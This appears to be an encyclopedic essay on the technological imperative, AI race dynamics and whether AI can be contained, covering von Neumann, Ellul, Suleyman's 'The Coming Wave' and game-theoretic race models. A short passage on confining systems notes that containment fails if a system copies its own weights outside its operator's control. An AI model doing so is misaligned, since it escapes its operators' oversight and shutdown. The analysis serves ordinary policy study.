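# Does competition force people to use every tool to the full, and can AI be contained?

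## What the claim says and where it comes from

Many writers on technology hold that competition leaves people little choice about their tools, because someone will build any tool that gives an advantage, rivals will copy it, and whoever abstains will lose ground. The strong form of this idea, the maximal-use claim, is that competition makes people use whatever tools they have as fully as they can. Writers have made similar arguments about factory machinery, nuclear weapons, spaceflight and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Some conclude that nobody will be able to contain powerful AI systems.

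The claim has a familiar everyday version. Suppose two of a delivery firm's competitors buy software that plans their drivers' routes. They now need fewer vans for the same number of parcels, so they bid lower for contracts. The firm's owner may dislike the software, and her drivers may dislike it more, but she will probably buy it before the next round of bids, even though nobody has ordered her to. Each firm that adopts the software makes it more costly for the remaining firms to do without it.

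### Four statements in one claim

Much of the claim's force comes from running together four statements that need quite different evidence:

1. Someone will develop the tool.
2. The tool will spread from its first users to others (a process known as diffusion).
3. Those who have the tool will use it to the full.
4. Nobody can stop this.

Each can be true while the next is false. British and French engineers developed a supersonic airliner, Concorde, but only two airlines ever bought it. A tool can also spread widely without anyone using it to the full, so it helps to distinguish adoption (whether an actor uses a technology at all) from intensity of use (how much the actor uses it after adopting it). The delivery firm may pay for the software and let its experienced drivers ignore it. And people can stop a practice even after it has reached full use. Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs),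 gases that damage the ozone layer, into refrigerators and spray cans across the world before governments banned the gases.

The word "nobody" is also ambiguous, because a legislature may be able to stop a way of using a tool that no single competitor can. A delivery firm that sends its drivers home to sleep will lose business if its rivals run their vans through the night. A law on driving hours solves this problem because it binds every firm, so a firm that obeys loses nothing to its competitors. States have no legislature above them, and much of the argument about AI is about whether governments can bind one another without one.

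Whether an argument needs the claim of full use also depends on its conclusion. A single catastrophic misuse of AI could happen if the technology spread to just one reckless user. But someone who predicts that companies will hand every decision to AI systems has to show that they will use AI to the full, and evidence that AI is widespread doesn't show that.

### The technological imperative

The older name for this group of ideas is the technological imperative, the doctrine that what can be done ought to be done, must be done or will be done. These are three different claims (a moral rule, a practical necessity and a forecast), and writers shift between them. The imperative belongs to technological determinism, a family of views on which technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Competition is only one of the reasons people have given for accepting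 the imperative.

Competition was the main reason John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory, gave for building the hydrogen bomb. American scientists split over whether to build one after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), an obituary in Life magazine, reports that for von Neumann the only open question was "when do we start calculating?", and he took a desk at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and started. The United States built the bomb. But Blair also records that von Neumann had urged the country to use atomic weapons before the Soviet Union could develop its own. The government did not take that advice, although few states have ever held a larger advantage over a rival than the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. The two episodes support the claim that competition forces states to develop powerful tools, but count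 against the claim that it forces them to use those tools to the full.

A few years later von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, set out a general case for the magazine Fortune. Industrial societies had so far absorbed the strains of new technology by expanding, into new territory and into larger political units. By the 1950s the earth had no such room left, while nuclear weapons, and before long perhaps control of the climate, would have effects across the whole globe. The obvious remedy was to ban the most dangerous technologies, and von Neumann rejected it on several grounds:

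- Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate them for long. Even military secrecy, he thought, keeps them apart for perhaps five years.
- The military value of a forbidden technique "puts a competitive premium on infringement". A ban would therefore need worldwide enforcement, and an authority capable of that could exist only once states had already resolved their conflicts.
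- Prohibition runs against the whole ethos of the industrial age, and people would accept it only after the disasters they feared had already happened.

He considered the objection about ethos the most important, ahead of the one about competition. Later writers who cite him for the maximal-use claim tend to leave out that ranking.

Von Neumann wrote that once possibilities such as climate control become actual, "they will be exploited". Yet he rejected the moral rule in the same essay, writing that what people could do "is no index to what should be done". The saying that technological possibilities are irresistible to man is attributed to him but does not appear in the essay. He recommended a long series of small, correct decisions and new political forms to go with them. His record as a forecaster is mixed. He thought that energy might be free within a few decades and that deliberate intervention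 in the climate would probably arrive in about the same time, on a scale hard to imagine. Neither has happened, so his prediction that climate control would be exploited remains untested.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave a different source for the pressure. In *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954, he argued that modern people no longer choose between methods, because once someone has calculated which is the most efficient, the matter is as settled as the fact that four is more than three. Ellul called this automatism. He described maximal use as a norm that modern society enforces. People accept as an axiom that they must produce whatever they can, and they hold that a machine "must be used to capacity", so leaving it idle looks antisocial. Ellul described this norm as a critic and hoped to alarm his readers.

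Some of Ellul's evidence counts against the claim. He noted that firms buy the patents on new machines and never put the machines into operation, because a company that replaced its equipment at the pace of invention would never earn back what the old equipment cost. He took this as a sign that technical progress would eventually break capitalism. Capitalism has survived, and a simpler explanation for the unused patents is that a firm that cares about profit sometimes does best by leaving the better machine unused. Competition and efficiency are therefore different pressures, and they can favor different choices. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has since built a theory in which military and economic competition is the selecting force.

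In the 1960s the imperative got its slogans, mostly from people who opposed it. The Canadian philosopher George Grant attacked the space programme in a speech in Toronto in October 1965. If a thing can be done, he said, "it must be done and it surely will be done", and he complained that nobody asked any more whether it served human good. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan used nearly the same words. On an American television panel about the moon landing in 1969, a fellow guest, Bill Moyers, reported him as saying that if something can be done it will be done. By 1974 McLuhan was writing that it "has to be done", which is a different claim. It is unclear whether Grant or McLuhan used the phrase first, according to *If it can be done, it must be done*, a web page from McLuhan's New Sciences that collects the early wordings.

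The planner Hasan Ozbekhan put the moral version in the subtitle of *The Triumph of Technology: "Can" Implies "Ought"*, first issued in 1967 by System Development Corporation, a company in Santa Monica, California. The paper describes its title as "almost a riddle". As a remedy, Ozbekhan proposed a kind of planning in which people settle their norms first and judge feasibility in light of them, instead of letting feasibility decide. The physicist Dennis Gabor is often listed among those who coined the slogan, but his lasting line suggests that people have a choice. He wrote in 1963 that the future cannot be predicted, "but futures can be invented". *You can't predict the future by inventing it* quotes this line in order to disagree with it.

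Technology out of control already had a history as a theme in political thought when Langdon Winner took it up in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). The best-known call to act against it came in 2000, when Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote in Wired magazine about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He feared that these would put self-replicating dangers within the reach of individuals, and he proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should give up certain lines of research altogether. Von Neumann had already dismissed that remedy as a "pseudosolution".

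### The Coming Wave

Mustafa Suleyman applied the argument to AI in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with the journalist Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and later became head of Microsoft AI. The book's central term is containment, which means the ability to monitor, curtail, control and, if need be, shut down a technology. The first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and the second-to-last "Containment Must Be Possible". In *AI's Wave*, a review for the journal Issues in Science and Technology, Mitcham and Fuchs (2024) estimate that three quarters of the book argues that containment is impossible.

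Suleyman argues from past examples that technologies spread in waves, in which use grows, costs fall, the technology improves, and use grows again. He expects AI and synthetic biology to be harder to contain than earlier waves because of four features, which Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) summarise in *The Coming Wave*, a review for the military journal Joint Force Quarterly. The technologies are general, with uses everywhere; they improve very fast; they are asymmetric, meaning that a small group can do disproportionate damage; and they increasingly operate without a person directing each step.

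The argument also rests on incentives. Every government wants to be at the technological frontier, for pride and security, but also fears what frontier technology may do to it. Companies see enormous financial rewards, and open research spreads results to everyone. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an excerpt from the book, Suleyman (2023) writes, "Advantage and control point in opposing directions." He supports regulation but doubts it will be enough, because it does not stop accidents or determined criminals, or change the strategic rivalry between states.

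This leads to a dilemma. If powerful tools spread freely, an accident or a small group of people could eventually cause a catastrophe. If governments try to make that impossible, they may have to watch every laboratory, every large computer and eventually every person who might misuse one, and a state with such powers would itself be a dystopia. Suleyman wants to avoid both outcomes. How hard that is depends on how much equipment a dangerous user needs, because inspectors can leave the public alone if they only have to watch a few large factories, but not if the technology runs on a laptop.

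The book closes with ten steps toward containment. Suleyman asks for a large programme of safety research, audits of safety measures, export controls to buy time, critics who build technology themselves, companies with purposes besides profit, governments that develop technology as well as regulate it, and international treaties. He also asks for a culture of caution among researchers, popular movements, and enough coordination for the other nine steps to reinforce one another.

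Suleyman's questions about what makes a technology containable are more useful for testing the claim, because they treat containment as a matter of degree rather than as simply impossible. Threats that need only basic computing are much more widespread than those that need fighter jets, because transistors have become cheap while jets have stayed expensive. Governments could ban CFCs partly because cheaper and safer refrigerants existed. Chemical weapons bring limited advantages and many drawbacks, so a state loses little by giving them up. By most of these measures AI is hard to contain, because it is general, consists largely of software, is getting cheaper, and promises great advantages to whoever leads in it. It is easier to contain in one respect, since its chips require rare machines, materials and knowledge that only a few places have.

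Reviewers accepted the alarm more readily than the rest of the argument. Mitcham and Fuchs write that professional historians of technology would call the wave metaphor simplistic. They do not explain why, but one problem is that a wave advances whether or not anyone pushes it, so a writer who describes technology as a wave assumes that nobody can stop it before offering any evidence. The metaphor also draws attention to inventions that spread around the world and away from those that never caught on. Historians have not agreed on a theory to replace it. The historian Lynn White compared a new device to an open door, which compels no one to enter. His colleague Melvin Kranzberg accepted this but called an open door an invitation, and asked whether anyone who has gone through it can turn back. He admitted that his field did not know whether technological determinism was true and might never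 agree on an answer.

Mitcham and Fuchs are harsher about the ten steps, many of which they find "deeply naive and unrealistic". Suleyman compares the safety research he wants to the Apollo programme. They reply with the economist Richard Nelson's distinction between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. The moon landing was a hard engineering problem with a clear goal. International AI safety resembles poverty because the parties disagree about the goal itself. Mitcham and Fuchs also ask what body could detect and prevent dangerous development across the world, and doubt that leadership by the European Union or the United States would be enough.

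Khooshabeh and Underwood think Suleyman is right about the problem but wrong about the remedy, which relies on strong nation-states. They agree that states that guard their sovereignty will compete, but they argue that this follows from a political order that people chose and could change by giving up some sovereignty to cooperate. If they are right, the claim that nobody can stop the process is true only under present arrangements. Von Neumann's old reply, that states able to build a shared authority would already have solved most of the problem, still has some weight. But he was thinking of outright bans on particular technologies, and an agreement that only limited a technology with a few identifiable suppliers might require less of states.

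### Two senses of containment

Suleyman's definition of containment covers two tasks that people often confuse. One is limiting spread, which means keeping a technology from most actors. The other is confining a system, which means keeping a running AI system within the limits people have set for it. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A company might confine its own system perfectly while ten rivals build systems just like it. Or three companies might keep the technology to themselves, and one of them might still lose control of its system.

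A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. In the simplest form of training, a computer feeds the model a huge amount of text or other data, measures how far each output is from the right one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, over and over. Compute means the computing work or capacity this takes. For a leading model, that is a great many specialised chips running for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model, as when someone types a question and gets an answer. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did, but a company with millions of customers runs many copies at once.

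The finished weights are computer files. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model, even without the developer's consent. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, so that they can refuse a customer or withdraw the model. Others publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models and which anyone may download and run.

The distinction between training and inference matters for limiting spread, which is much easier before and during training than after the weights are released or leaked. Chips are physical objects that few firms can make, so a government can count them, tax them or block their export, whereas weights can be copied as easily as any other file. Confining a system is the job of its operator, who decides what the system can reach, watches what it does and keeps the means to turn it off. Both efforts fail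 if the system, or a thief, copies the weights to a computer outside the operator's control, because the copy will keep running even if the operator shuts down its own machines.

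## Why competition is supposed to force people to use what works

The owner of the delivery firm bought route-planning software because her rivals had it. Extended to armies and states, her case becomes an argument modelled on natural selection:

1. Competing actors, whether firms, armies or states, differ in the tools they adopt.
2. Some tools add to the economic or military power of those who adopt them.
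3. Actors without these tools lose ground until rivals defeat them or buy them up, unless they copy the tools first.
4. In the long run, therefore, the effective tools prevail, whatever anyone prefers.

A society could in principle unlearn the norm of efficiency that Ellul described. But the selection argument holds even if nobody wants this result and most people dislike a machine, as long as a few people adopt it and prosper.

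Political scientists have used this reasoning to explain why the world consists of states. In late medieval Europe, kingdoms existed alongside other forms of political organisation, such as leagues of trading cities. Spruyt (1994) argued in *Institutional selection in international relations* that sovereign territorial states had an advantage over these alternatives because they standardised weights and measures, ran more orderly economies and could wage war more effectively.

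The same premises now appear in writing about AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that even states with no wish to dominate others put their own strength first, because no authority stands above them and help from others is uncertain. AI raises the stakes because automated labour could become the source of economic competitiveness, and military AI could let one state dominate its rivals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to companies as well. It predicts that AI systems will make better and faster decisions about investment and supply, so firms that hand over control will outcompete and eventually displace firms that insist on close human oversight. This prediction is close to the pure form of the maximal-use claim, because companies would delegate authority to AI systems and not merely buy them.

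### Military-economic adaptationism

Allan Dafoe published the most careful version of the argument in 2015. Scholars of technology had mostly used "technological determinism" as an insult for theories they wanted to dismiss. Dafoe thought the determinists were often partly right but lacked a mechanism. He proposed one called military-economic adaptationism, in which economic and military competition keeps the development of technology and society on a narrow set of paths because societies that leave those paths lose to societies that stay on them.

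In this theory, competition selects tools together with the skills and institutions that support them. An army that adopts tanks also needs mechanics, fuel depots and officers trained in a new kind of battle, and its country needs factories and a way to pay for them. A government that wants only the tanks may therefore end up with the rest too.

Dafoe treated his theory, military-economic adaptationism, as a special case of a broader one he called sociotechnical selectionism. In the broader theory, people produce many variants of a technology, and some process, which the theory does not specify, keeps a few of them. In Dafoe's special case, war and markets do the selecting. In constructivist accounts, the tastes and disputes of social groups do it. In the best-known constructivist study, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker traced how the bicycle got its shape. Athletic young men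 liked the dangerous high-wheeled model, many other riders wanted something safer, and the low-wheeled bicycle won only after racing had shown that air-filled tyres made it fast as well.

Constructivists and determinists can therefore both be right, depending mainly on the scale of analysis. Countries chose different gauges, routes and owners for their railways, and anyone who studies a single line will find politicians and engineers who could have decided otherwise. But anyone who compares all the industrial countries of 1900 will find that every one of them had built railways, an outcome they were not free to avoid.

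The mechanism also requires that the competition be severe, that the tool give its users power in that particular competition, and that the losers disappear or imitate the winners. A monopoly, or a state without dangerous neighbours, can keep an inferior method for a long time.

The distinction of scale is less reassuring for AI than for railways. A badly planned branch line never endangered railways elsewhere. If one AI system's failure could do damage across the world, then local matters, such as which company builds the system first and with what safeguards, have global consequences. Dafoe's theory does not settle these matters, even if it is entirely correct.

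Dafoe later extended the argument with Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), which examines how competitive pressure and technology shape the internal structure of states. (Anarchy here means only that no government stands above them.) Kulveit and colleagues explain why this matters for citizens. Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which has given people some influence over their governments. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less, and their citizens take less part in politics. A state that drew both its income and its security from AI would depend on its people even less. If such states outcompeted the others, representation could decline even if no government set out to end it.

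### Two broader versions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a related conclusion without assuming competition. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He compared research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour determines which piles grow first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box eventually fills. He argued that neglected capabilities will arrive by an indirect route, or general progress will make them so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

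Bostrom noted two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach, however long people tried. Or people might never develop the only technology that provides it, even though they could and other research continued. One can also accept the conjecture but doubt that research will continue. In one future Bostrom considered, a very stable political system, supported by surveillance, chooses to keep things as they are.

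The conjecture concerns what people will be able to do, so it is not an argument against containment. Bostrom wrote that having a capability does not mean anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all, and that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and the laws in force when they do. He also counted institutions and procedures as technology. By that definition, the capabilities people eventually obtain should include better ways to inspect laboratories and enforce treaties, if such things are possible.

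A second broad version comes from biology. Alfred Lotka, an American scientist best known for his equations on predators and prey, proposed in two 1922 papers that natural selection favours organisms that capture more of the available energy and use it to preserve themselves. The total flow of energy through living things should therefore rise as long as some usable energy remains uncaptured. Lotka included people in this and expected them to learn to use some of the sunlight that now goes to waste. The ecologist Howard Odum developed the idea into the maximum power principle and applied it to human economies.

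The maximum power principle is about maximum useful output, which is reached by working each part at a moderate load, although the name suggests running every machine flat out. In 1955 Odum and Richard Pinkerton worked out that an idealised machine delivers the most power at half its maximum efficiency. For example, a falling weight can pull up another weight over a pulley. If the two are almost equal, very little energy is wasted, but the load hardly moves. If the load is very light, it shoots up, but little useful work gets done. A load in between gets the most useful work done per second.

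The principle also fits economic competition badly. A firm that installs lamps needing a tenth of the electricity gains on its rivals by using less energy. Someone else may use the electricity it saves, but then the principle predicts only total energy use and gives no reason to expect full use of any particular tool.

### How much the selection argument supports

How fast selection works depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose that the firms with a new tool grow 10 per cent a year relative to the firms without it, and that nobody copies anybody. If R is the combined size of the firms with the tool divided by the combined size of those without it, then after t years

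R(t) = R(0) × 1.10^t

R must rise from 1/99 to 99 for the firms with the tool to go from 1 per cent of the industry to 99 per cent, which takes about 96 years. With an advantage of 2 per cent, it takes about 464 years. A large advantage can transform an industry within a decade, but a small one may never prevail, because laws, tastes and the tools themselves will change many times over such long periods.

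Imitation is much faster, since a manager who reads about a rival's success can copy it within months. But imitation depends on preferences, which the argument was supposed to do without, because somebody has to notice the success, want it and have the resources to copy it. This matters most for states, because conquest has eliminated very few of them since 1945, whereas markets eliminate firms every day. Governments therefore feel the pressure mainly through the example of others. They follow those examples unevenly, depending on how threatened they feel and how much money and labour they can draw from their societies. Rivalry does seem to speed up adoption. Countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated in a few states, according to *Technological change and the international system*, which covers about two hundred years.

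A separate problem concerns how fully an actor uses a tool after adopting it. Take a company that can let an AI system answer any share x of its customers' calls. Automating all of them would save 100 (in thousands of dollars, say) in wages. The system makes mistakes, however, and these grow more expensive as the share rises, because the company automates the easy calls first. If the mistakes cost 80x², the company gains

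100x − 80x²

The company gains the most, about 31, when x is 0.625. It gains 20 if it automates every call and nothing if it automates none. A company that refuses the system will therefore lose ground to competitors, and so will one that uses it for everything. The selection argument supports using whatever gives an edge only until further use stops adding to that edge, which is a much weaker claim than maximal use.

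The best share of calls to automate rises as the system improves. If the cost of mistakes falls from 80x² to 50x², the company does best by automating every call, and competition then pushes it towards full use. Kulveit and colleagues' forecast depends on AI reaching that point in nearly every kind of mental work. They may be right, but this is a prediction about how good AI will become, and we cannot confirm it by reasoning about competition.

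Governments also influence what counts as an advantage. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers who hire people must observe minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions, while AI systems carry few such costs. Part of AI's advantage over human workers therefore comes from legislation, and legislators could reduce it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will, because companies that profit from automation will spend part of the profit on influencing policy and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. The example is fair, but it also shows the limits of such influence, since many countries eventually restricted smoking and tobacco advertising.

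### Objections from values, testability and belief

Critics of the technological imperative object that "can implies ought", the idea in Ozbekhan's subtitle, holds only if one adds a value, such as the wish to stay ahead. The owner of the delivery firm must buy the software if she wants to keep her contracts, but not if she would rather run a smaller business or retire.

A defender can reply that the selection argument is a prediction about which practices will become common, not a moral judgment. The owner's retirement supports the prediction, because her contracts go to firms that use the software. MacIntyre (2015) defends this kind of descriptive determinism in *Material Culture and Technological Determinism*, arguing that its two basic theses, that technology is inexorable and that it is autonomous, are both plausible on a naturalistic view, which treats human affairs as part of the natural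 world.

The reply answers the logical complaint, but it assumes that people who reject the tool drop out of the competition, and some do not. A monastery with its own land, for example, can ignore efficient farming for centuries. Values also determine what people compete for, so competition can protect an older practice. Orchestras compete hard for audiences and musicians, but none has gained by replacing its violinists with loudspeakers, because the audience comes to hear violinists.

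Another objection is that nothing could refute the argument. If airlines decline to buy Concorde, a determinist can say that it gave them no real advantage. If an army gives up a weapon, the determinist can say that the weapon never worked well. Once "effective" means "whatever prevailed", the claim that effective tools prevail is true by definition and predicts nothing. The title of Matthijs Maas's essay *No True Scotland* alludes to this problem. It refers to the man who insists that no true Scotsman would do a certain thing, and says that any Scotsman who does it is not a true one. Maas proposes a permissive rule for admitting historical cases as evidence. Under this rule, surprising gaps in the technology of premodern societies should carry some weight, though one may doubt how much they reveal about the modern world.

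Biologists faced the same complaint about "the survival of the fittest", and they answered it by measuring traits separately from survival. A determinist can do the same by stating in advance what a tool is good for, how strong the competition is and how long adoption should take. Concorde halved the flight time across the Atlantic, so it counts against a prediction that the fastest aircraft would prevail, but not against a prediction that airlines would choose the lowest cost per seat. A permissive rule about which tools count has its own drawback. It lets in many tools that people neglected simply because they had no use for them, and we learn little from those cases about whether people can resist a tool that would help them win.

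The last objection is that belief in inevitability helps to bring about what it predicts. A laboratory head who is convinced that a rival will build a dangerous system anyway has a reason to build it first, and the rival can reason the same way. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loop in the labour market. When people expect machines to take over a task, firms and workers stop investing in the human skill, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more attractive. The belief also has political effects. Dotson (2015) connects it with technocracy, or government by experts, and examines how everyday experience leads citizens to see certain technologies as obligatory. Citizens who see them that way have little reason to demand a vote on them.

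Critics say that describing artificial general intelligence as inevitable "deprives citizens of agency". Dafoe responded in a later interview, *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, that groups who want to shape history gain nothing from "a naive model of what's possible" and should put their effort where it can have a lasting effect. This is good advice if the determinist's model is accurate, but spreading that model may still change what is possible.

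The objection applies to some cases much more than to others. A firm whose rivals deliver parcels for half the price will go bankrupt whatever anyone believes about technology. Belief matters far more for tools that do not yet exist, because nobody can measure their advantage and people act on what they expect it to be. The race to build more powerful AI is partly driven by such expectations, but one laboratory changing its mind would not stop it. In a bank run, likewise, each depositor withdraws her money because she expects the others to, and a single depositor who stays calm just loses her savings. Governments largely stopped runs by ordinary depositors with deposit insurance, which made it safe to leave money in the bank. A race driven by expectations might need a similar arrangement, under which a laboratory that slows down does not lose its position.

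Such arrangements are hard for states that recognise no common authority, but that condition may not be permanent. The political scientist Alexander Wendt started from the same anarchy as the determinists but predicted that it would end. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), he argued that anarchy makes weapons and war ever more destructive, and that this and people's struggle for recognition push states through five stages towards a world state. A world state is a single body with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. It could set limits on AI that bind all competitors, as a law on driving hours binds all delivery firms.

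If rivalry produces ever more powerful weapons, one can argue either that nobody will restrain them or that somebody eventually must. Few readers will find the second argument convincing as a proof of world government, and the first deserves the same caution as a proof that technology is unstoppable. Such reasoning can expose bad inferences, such as the step from widespread use to full use. It can also identify, but not measure, the quantities that decide the outcome: how large a tool's advantage is, how quickly losers fail or copy, and how long rivals need to reach an agreement.

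## What mathematical models of technology races show

Whether competition forces anyone to use a tool to the full depends on what each competitor gains and loses, which game theorists write in a payoff table. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, can each race (develop AI at full speed) or hold back. The first number in each cell is the value of the result to A, and the second is its value to B.

| | B holds back | B races |
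|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This game is the prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own choice, is for both to race.

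Suppose also that if either laboratory races, it creates a risk of a disaster that would hurt both equally, and that this risk lowers each one's payoff by 2 on average. Both payoffs then fall by 2 in every cell except the one where both laboratories hold back.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A races | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B races, A still does better by racing (−1 against −2). But if B holds back, A now does better by holding back too (3 against 2). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while each is tempted to chase a hare. The game has two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race, and the outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do. A laboratory that trusts its rival's promise to hold back will therefore hold back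 too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would race.

### Which game AI resembles

The usual explanation for why companies keep building something they consider dangerous is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that if it doesn't build the technology, someone else will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, disputes this explanation. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had already done so in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay for Time. She argued that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case rushing is a losing move for a laboratory. She compared this to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person sprints because he thinks someone else might, and because he trusts himself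 to sprint more carefully than they would.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguished what people do from what is in their interest. In Grace's analogy, several cities are dragging wooden horses through their gates as fast as they can, each afraid that an enemy will get the treasure first. That doesn't make it wise to have the biggest horse, because nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss attempts at coordination. Both arguments require racing to be in the racers' interest, which the fact that they are racing doesn't establish.

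In the tables, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the expected loss from disaster exceeds 1, which is what A gains by racing against a rival that holds back. So Grace is right that a large enough danger changes the game. But in the stag hunt both laboratories may still race, because racing is the better choice for each if the other races. Restraint is better for a laboratory whatever its rival does only if a second racer adds a lot of danger. For example, if the expected loss when both race is 4 instead of 2, A gets −3 by joining the race and −2 by staying out.

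Laboratories may also disagree about the danger, and one sceptic is enough to start a race. If A puts the expected loss at 0.5, it believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma and races. B puts the loss at 2 and would hold back if A did, but B can see that A won't, so B races too. Grace lists the quantities that matter in a more realistic game, including how much safety a slower pace provides, how bad it is to come second, and how others respond. The more elaborate models differ mainly in what they assume about these quantities.

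### Cutting corners to finish first

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), teams choose how much safety to give up, not just whether to race. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

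Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. Gain and loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

or, if that comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Halving the enmity makes two teams perfectly safe and brings the risk with five teams down to 60 per cent. A higher μ also helps, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping.

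Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Take two teams with full enmity and μ = 2. If they know nothing about capabilities, including their own, they take full precautions and the risk is zero. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak will take fewer precautions. If each knows both capabilities, the risk is 42 per cent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind will also take fewer precautions. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. When teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk instead of raising it, because a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

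A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, further qualifies the finding. Teams that learn each other's capabilities may start cutting corners if they find they are closely matched, but they may compete less if they find they are far apart. In the paper's model, races in which a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning are at least as dangerous, for most parameter values, as races in which a small lead matters less.

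### Racing and pacing over time

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team makes one choice and can't change it, so no team can agree to slow down only if the others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any moment in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They wanted to know when self-interest would lead such firms to slow down, as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had just urged the industry to do.

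Each firm develops at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past development. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can occur while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs given that it has not happened yet. The hazard may grow with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at rate b with its rival's, where a is larger than b.

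The simplest case has a constant hazard h everywhere above the threshold and two firms that start level, exactly on it. If both pace, meaning that they advance at speed g together with the threshold, profits grow at rate g(a − b) without any danger. If both race, profits grow at the full rate a − b, but the firms may lose everything at any time. With a discount rate r, and with today's annual profit as the unit, a firm's future profits are worth

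pacing: 1 / (r − g(a − b))

racing: 1 / (r + h − (a − b))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b)

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by pacing. If a − b is 0.10, g is 0.5 and the discount rate is 0.15 a year, the cutoff is a hazard of 0.05 a year. Pacing is worth 10 at any hazard, while racing is worth 14.3 at a hazard of 0.02 and 6.7 at a hazard of 0.10.

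This compares what the firms get if they move together, and the prisoner's dilemma shows that such a comparison doesn't by itself determine what they will do. Below the cutoff it does, because a firm that races from a level start can never fall behind, since nobody can go faster, and its rival can't make the race any more dangerous than it already is. By racing, each firm can therefore guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does. When that value exceeds the value of pacing, no agreement to pace will last.

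Above the cutoff, pacing can sustain itself. Fudenberg and Koh describe a plan in which a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, the leader chooses the best moment to stop and wait for it, and the two then advance together at the threshold. But racing may remain an equilibrium as well, and that depends on a separate condition. Consider a leader at the threshold whose rival races no matter what. By pacing for a while, the leader escapes the hazard h, but it gives up 1 − g units of capability per year, each of which would have raised its profit at rate a. It gains by slowing down only if

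h > (1 − g)a

Above this second cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing in every situation is not. The condition no longer includes the rival's effect b, because the rival races anyway. Both patterns are therefore possible over a range of hazards (1 − g)b wide. The more a firm suffers from its rival's progress, the wider the range in which two firms can get stuck in a race that both would rather avoid.

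To complete the example, let a be 0.30 and b 0.20. The second cutoff is then 0.15.

| Hazard per year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibrium plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | racing |
| 0.06 | 10 | 9.1 | racing and pacing |
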